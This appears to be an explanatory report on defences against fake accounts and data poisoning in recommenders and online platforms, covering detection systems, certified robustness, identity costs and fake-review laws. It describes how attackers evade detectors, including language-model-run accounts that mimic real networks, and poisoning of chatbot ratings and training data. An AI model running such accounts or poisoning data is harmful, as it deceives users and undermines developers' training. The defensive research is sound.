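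## What limits the influence of fake accounts?

Platforms can find and remove fake accounts, limit how much any group of accounts can change, make identities more expensive, or rely on the law to deter people who pay for fake accounts. Detection has the strongest record. One system found more than two million malicious accounts on Facebook and Instagram in a month, although AI-run accounts may make such methods less reliable. Some recommenders have a mathematical guarantee that limits the influence of fake users, but under the default settings of the best-known method, the guarantee covers at most 10 fake users among 943 real ones. Strict identity checks could make attacks much more expensive, while reducing privacy and access. The laws are new and have led to few cases about fake engagement.

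### Unusual ratings and shared timing

The simplest way to spot a fake customer is to look for unusual ratings. One common measure averages how far a user's scores are from other people's, and gives more weight to items that few people have rated:

deviation = (1/*k*) Σ |*r*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ| / *c*ᵢ

Here *k* is the number of items the user rated, *r*ᵢ is the user's score for an item, *m*ᵢ is the item's average score and *c*ᵢ is its number of ratings. A five-star rating adds 0.2 to the sum for a kettle that averages three stars from ten ratings, but only 0.002 for a toaster with the same average from 1,000 ratings.

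On the smaller MovieLens dataset, a detector that combined several such measures missed at most 6% of the fake users from simple attacks. When the attacker had optimised the ratings against a neural-network recommender, the detector missed between 23% and 38%. It also wrongly flagged about 13% of real users, even though it had trained on examples of the same attack. At error rates like these, a site with a million real users and 10,000 fake ones would flag about 127,000 real users and 6,600 fake ones, so only one flagged account in 20 would be fake. The measures also don't work on a system that records only what people clicked or played, because there are no ratings to compare.

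Accounts that look plausible individually may still stand out as a group. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, which Facebook and Instagram used to find accounts that kept acting together. It treats two accounts' actions as a match if they involve the same target, or come from the same internet address, within a set time such as an hour. To measure the accounts' similarity, it divides the number of matches by the total number of actions, counting each matching pair once. If two accounts each follow ten people in a week and eight of those actions match, their similarity is 8/(10 + 10 − 8), or 0.67. SynchroTrap groups similar accounts and flags any group above a certain size.

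In one month, the detection system found more than two million accounts in 1,156 campaigns. Security specialists checked a random sample of these accounts and judged over 99% of the sample malicious, but this check doesn't show how many malicious accounts the system missed. The system also looks for hijacked accounts that belong to real people, so the total isn't a count of fake identities.

An attacker can avoid SynchroTrap by spreading actions out over time, but the system limits how fast even someone with unlimited accounts can act without being noticed. This limit would hurt sellers of fake likes, whose customers often set deadlines, more than a kettle maker who is willing to wait six months.

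### Following friendships

Graph methods look at who is connected to whom. They assume that fake accounts can easily befriend each other but have few friends among real people. *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues) presents SybilRank, which is based on this idea.

Imagine starting at an account known to be real, moving to one of its friends at random, then to one of that friend's friends, and so on. If few friendships link real accounts to fake ones, a short walk will rarely end at a fake account. SybilRank calculates the probabilities directly, without simulating each walk. It divides a fixed amount of "trust" among some known real accounts, and at every step each account shares its trust equally among its friends:

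*T*ₖ(*v*) = Σ *T*ₖ₋₁(*u*)/*d*(*u*)

The sum covers all the friends *u* of account *v*, and *d*(*u*) is *u*'s number of friends. If the process ran long enough, an account's trust would depend only on its number of friends, regardless of where the trust started. SybilRank therefore stops early, after a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the network's size. It then divides each account's trust by its number of friends, so that popular accounts have no advantage, and ranks the accounts by the result.

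The team ran SybilRank on Tuenti, then Spain's leading social network, with about 11 million users. Staff checked samples from the bottom of the ranking and found that almost all of the lowest 50,000 accounts were fake, as were about 90% of the lowest 200,000. Only about 5% of the accounts that users reported were fake. The team estimated that finding 180,000 fakes would take staff about 570 hours with SybilRank and 10,300 hours with user reports.

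Above the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts, the share of fakes dropped abruptly to about 50% and then to 10%. Some fake accounts had befriended many real users, which breaks the assumption behind the method. *Íntegro* (Boshmaf, Logothetis and colleagues, 2015) notes that attackers could connect their accounts to 1,000 users for $26 or less.

Their solution, also called Íntegro, looks for the real people who are likely to accept fake friends. It predicts these from details such as how many friends someone has and how recently they updated their profile. An attacker can disguise a fake account but doesn't control how its victims behave. Íntegro then reduces the weight of every friendship that involves a likely victim:

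weight = min{1, 2(1 − *p*)}

Here *p* is the higher of the two friends' estimated probabilities of being a victim. A friendship with someone whose probability is 0.95 has a weight of 0.1, so only a little trust can pass through it to a fake account.

In a later test at Tuenti, 95% of the 20,000 accounts that Íntegro ranked lowest were fake, compared with 43% for SybilRank. SybilRank had done far better on the same network before, so a single deployment is a poor guide to how well such a method will keep working. Facebook tested another method, SybilEdge, which looks at whom a new account sends friend requests to and how those people respond. According to *Friend or Faux* (2020), it worked well on accounts that had sent only a few requests. Catching accounts this early matters because fake likes can take effect within hours.

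None of these graph methods would help a shopping site where customers don't add each other as friends. The kettle maker's fake customers would leave ratings and page views, but no friendships to examine.

### When AI runs the accounts

Detectors often rely on the assumption that automated accounts behave consistently and write in a narrow range of ways. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) argues that this assumption fails for accounts run by language models, which can vary both their behaviour and their writing.

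Fake accounts can also imitate the structure of a real social network. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026) simulated a network in which language models wrote posts and chose connections. Graph-based detectors that reach F1 scores of 85% to 95% on older datasets scored 60% to 70% on this one. When a small language model ran the accounts, the detectors' accuracy was 61.9%, compared with 80.5% and 72.7% on two earlier AI-generated networks.

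These accounts existed only in a simulation. A real platform can also check devices, internet addresses and phone numbers, and Meta still finds AI-run networks through such traces. But the results weaken the case for relying on friendships alone to detect fake accounts, since an AI could gradually build realistic friendships at little cost.

### Limiting what fake users can change

Another approach is to assume that some fake users will get through and to limit the damage they can do. PORE, Jia and colleagues' method, trains many small recommenders in the hope that most will have no fake users in their training data.

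PORE trains a recommender only on the ratings of a random sample of users, then uses it to recommend one item to each of them. It repeats this with up to 100,000 different samples. Each recommendation counts as a vote, and a user's final list contains the ten items with the most votes. If a site has 943 real users and one fake one, a random sample of 200 will leave out the fake user 79% of the time. The attack has no effect on the votes from those samples.

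This makes it possible to guarantee that at least *r* of a user's ten usual recommendations will survive, whatever ratings the fake users give. To leave fewer than *r* of them on the list, an attacker must push at least 11 − *r* rival items above the *r*th strongest usual one. The attacker has only a limited number of extra votes to divide among those rivals. The guarantee holds if, for some number *c* from 1 to 11 − *r*,

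*p*ᵣ > (*P*_c + σ)/*c*

Here *p*ᵣ is the share of samples that vote for the *r*th strongest usual item, and *P*_c is the combined share for the *c* weakest of the 11 − *r* leading rivals. The last term, σ, represents the votes that fake users could add. With *n* real users, *e* fake ones and samples of *s* people,

σ = [*s*/(*n* + *e*)] × C(*n* + *e*, *s*)/C(*n*, *s*) − *s*/*n*

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* people from *a*. In the example with 943 real users, σ is about 0.057 for one fake user. Suppose the fifth-strongest item gets votes from 1.5% of all samples, and the six leading rivals get 0.5% each. Then (0.03 + 0.057)/6 is 0.0145, just below 0.015, so at least five of the ten recommendations are safe. A second fake user would raise σ to 0.129 and break that guarantee.

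The formula also limits how many fake users the guarantee can withstand. Even if every recommender makes the same first choice for a user, the guarantee disappears once fewer than about one in 11 samples is free of fake users. With Jia and colleagues' default settings, this happens at 11 fake users on a dataset with 943 real users, and at 28 on one with 6,040. Most users would lose their guarantee with fewer fake users than that. PORE still improves on a guarantee adapted from earlier work on classifiers. On a dataset of 10 million ratings, a single fake user reduced that earlier guarantee to zero.

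PORE reduces accuracy only slightly. The table shows the share of top-ten recommendations that matched films the user had rated but that were withheld from the recommender.

| Dataset and type of recommender | Ordinary recommender | PORE |
|---|---|---|
| 943 users, item similarity | 33.1% | 33.3% |
| 943 users, personalised ranking | 35.0% | 35.2% |
| 6,040 users, item similarity | 27.0% | 26.3% |
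| 6,040 users, personalised ranking | 32.4% | 36.3% |

These figures come from larger samples of 300 and 1,000 users, which would lower the upper limits to 6 and 13 fake users. Jia and colleagues found that sample size had little effect on accuracy when there was no attack, so the main drawback is probably the computing power required.

Scaling up this defense would be harder. On a site with a million real users, any guarantee against 10,000 fake ones would require limiting each sample to about 240 users. A recommender trained on so few users would have no data on most products, and each user would appear in only about one sample in 4,000.

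The guarantee also applies to untargeted attacks, which try to make recommendations worse in general, but the kettle maker wants to promote one product. Even if eight of a shopper's ten recommendations are guaranteed to stay, the kettle can take one of the other two places. Jia and colleagues leave it to future work to set a limit on how many people could see a promoted item.

Adversarial training offers no such guarantee but can be used against promotion. Fake ratings work by shifting the numbers that represent users and items. During training, the developer repeatedly looks for the small shift that would do the most harm, then trains the recommender to work well despite it:

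total error = *L*(Θ) + λ*L*(Θ + Δ)

*L* is the prediction error, Θ is all the numbers in the model, Δ is the most harmful shift within a size limit, and λ sets how much weight that shift gets. The size of the shift is hard to choose because attacks affect only some users. *Improving the Shortest Plank* (2024) argues that small shifts leave the most vulnerable users with too little protection.

*Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) sets a different size of training perturbation for each user. This reduced the average success rate of attacks by 44.9% compared with the best earlier defence, and improved recommendation quality by 13.8% over the undefended model. The 44.9% reduction is relative, so an attack that reached 20% of users under the earlier defence would still reach about 11%. An attacker who knows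 about the new defence may find ratings that work better against it.

### Making identities more expensive

A platform that can't tell fake users from real ones can still make fake accounts more expensive. Phone checks do this poorly, since a verification code often costs only a few cents. Giving less weight to new accounts forces an attacker to wait or to buy old ones. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) found 38,253 accounts for sale on 11 marketplaces, with a total asking price of more than $64 million. The average is almost $1,700 per account, compared with a few cents for a basic one, although a few expensive listings may make up much of the total. Age and followers seem to raise the price, but an age check won't stop a buyer with enough money.

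Checking identity documents sets a stricter limit, because most people have only one identity. From 2007, South Korea required users of large websites to verify their identity before posting. In 2011, hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. The Constitutional Court struck down the requirement in 2012 as a violation of free speech. A database of verified identities is a target for hackers, and the stolen details can help criminals pass later identity checks. Document checks also exclude people who have no official proof of identity, a group the World Bank estimated in 2022 at about 850 million.

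Proof-of-personhood credentials are meant to limit each person to one account without revealing who they are. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) set out the case for them in *Personhood Credentials*. An issuer, such as a government, checks that someone is a real person who doesn't already have a credential. The person's device then uses the credential to produce a different code for each website. A website can recognise someone who tries to register twice, but two websites can't compare codes to find out whether they share a user. This approach is appealing because it doesn't depend on spotting AI. Even a program that writes exactly like a person would need a thousand people to supply a thousand credentials.

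People might well rent out their credentials for money. If they charged €20 each, the 162 fake visitors who could make the kettle appear on the toaster's page would cost €3,240 instead of about €23, and 10,000 fake users would cost €200,000. These costs would deter many small businesses, but perhaps not a government trying to influence an election. Criminals could also steal credentials or hijack the accounts of people who have them. If a site accepts credentials from five issuers, one person might be able to open five accounts.

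The privacy protection depends on the issuer, too. It may have to collect sensitive data to ensure nobody registers twice. In March 2024, Spain's data protection agency ordered Worldcoin, which scans people's irises to issue such credentials, to stop collecting data in the country. An issuer that can refuse or revoke a credential could also shut someone out of much of the internet if enough websites require one. These risks are easier to justify for voting on a product's rating than for reading or posting, so a site could ask for a credential only when someone votes.

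### Laws against fake engagement

In the United States, the main law is the *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), issued by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. It bans fake reviews, payment for reviews on the condition that they are positive or negative, and reviews by a company's staff who don't disclose their connection to it. It also bans buying and selling fake followers and views, but only if the buyer knew or had reason to know they were fake and they misrepresent the buyer's influence for a commercial purpose, according to NutraIngredients-USA's *FTC announces Final Rule banning fake reviews and testimonials* (2024). The FTC says that advertising agencies and review brokers can also be liable.

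The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to Crowell & Moring's *Keeping it Real*. If the kettle maker posted 100 fake reviews and a court counted each one separately, the company could owe up to $5.3 million for using accounts that cost about €14. But that penalty is unlikely unless someone traces the reviews to the company.

The rule took full effect in October 2024, and enforcement began slowly. The FTC sent warning letters to ten companies on 22 December 2025, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC Issues Warning Letters Over Consumer Review Rule* (2026). The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) gave recipients five business days to explain how they would comply. Inside Privacy's *Consumer Reviews Rule* reports that the Department of Justice and the state of Illinois filed a complaint against Premium Home Service on 11 May 2026, seeking civil penalties under the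 rule.

In another FTC case, the clothing retailer SHEIN agreed in November 2026 to pay $100 million over several practices, including suppressing negative reviews (Newsroom America, 2026). Hiding genuine complaints can bias a recommender as much as adding false praise, and it requires no fake accounts.

The US rule's ban on fake followers and views wouldn't cover a purely political campaign like the one in Romania. It also may not apply to page views that only a recommender system counts, because it targets signs of influence that people can see.

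The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned fake reviews since April 2025. It covers businesses that write or commission them, and it requires websites that publish reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fakes. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court. In 2025, Google and Amazon settled the regulator's investigations under older law by promising to do more against fake reviews.

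The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess serious risks to matters such as elections and consumer protection, including how fake or automated use of their services affects those risks. They must then take reasonable steps to reduce them. The European Commission is testing how this duty applies to fake engagement in an unfinished case against TikTok. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its paid blue ticks misled users about which accounts X had verified. That decision concerned deceptive design, not the duty to assess risks.

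Outsiders can help enforce such a duty by finding what a platform has missed. Reset's *Under the Radar* describes networks with more than 340,000 fake Facebook pages and argues that they raise questions about Meta's compliance. A large number of fake pages doesn't by itself prove a breach, because the law requires reasonable measures, not perfect detection.

The EU's AI Act mentions data poisoning by name. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate their training data. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and some medical devices, but not ordinary shopping recommendations or general chatbots. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI in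 regulated products. Article 15 regulates developers and sets no penalty for people who plant poisoned data.

### Which routes these limits protect

Because not all four routes depend on accounts, each limit protects some of them much better than others.

| Limit | Clicks, likes and ratings | Ratings of a chatbot's answers | Pages read while answering | Text copied into training sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
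| Finding fake accounts | Useful, but weaker against realistic accounts | Useful if the developer checks before separating votes from accounts | Can remove forum posts and fake votes, but not independent websites | Useful only on sites that require accounts |
| PORE and adversarial training | PORE preserves some recommendations; adversarial training can reduce promotion | Neither study tested this | No protection | No protection; PORE would require training many language models |
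| More expensive identities | Strong if each person has one vote | Strong if the developer also limits votes per person | Limits fake votes on forums | Little effect on someone with a website |
| Law | Bans some fake reviews and followers; the largest EU platforms must assess fake use | No specific ban on dishonest votes | Covers fake reviews that a chatbot might read | The AI Act covers only high-risk systems |

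For text in training sets, file hashes, delayed snapshots and better filters address the problem more directly than any check on accounts.
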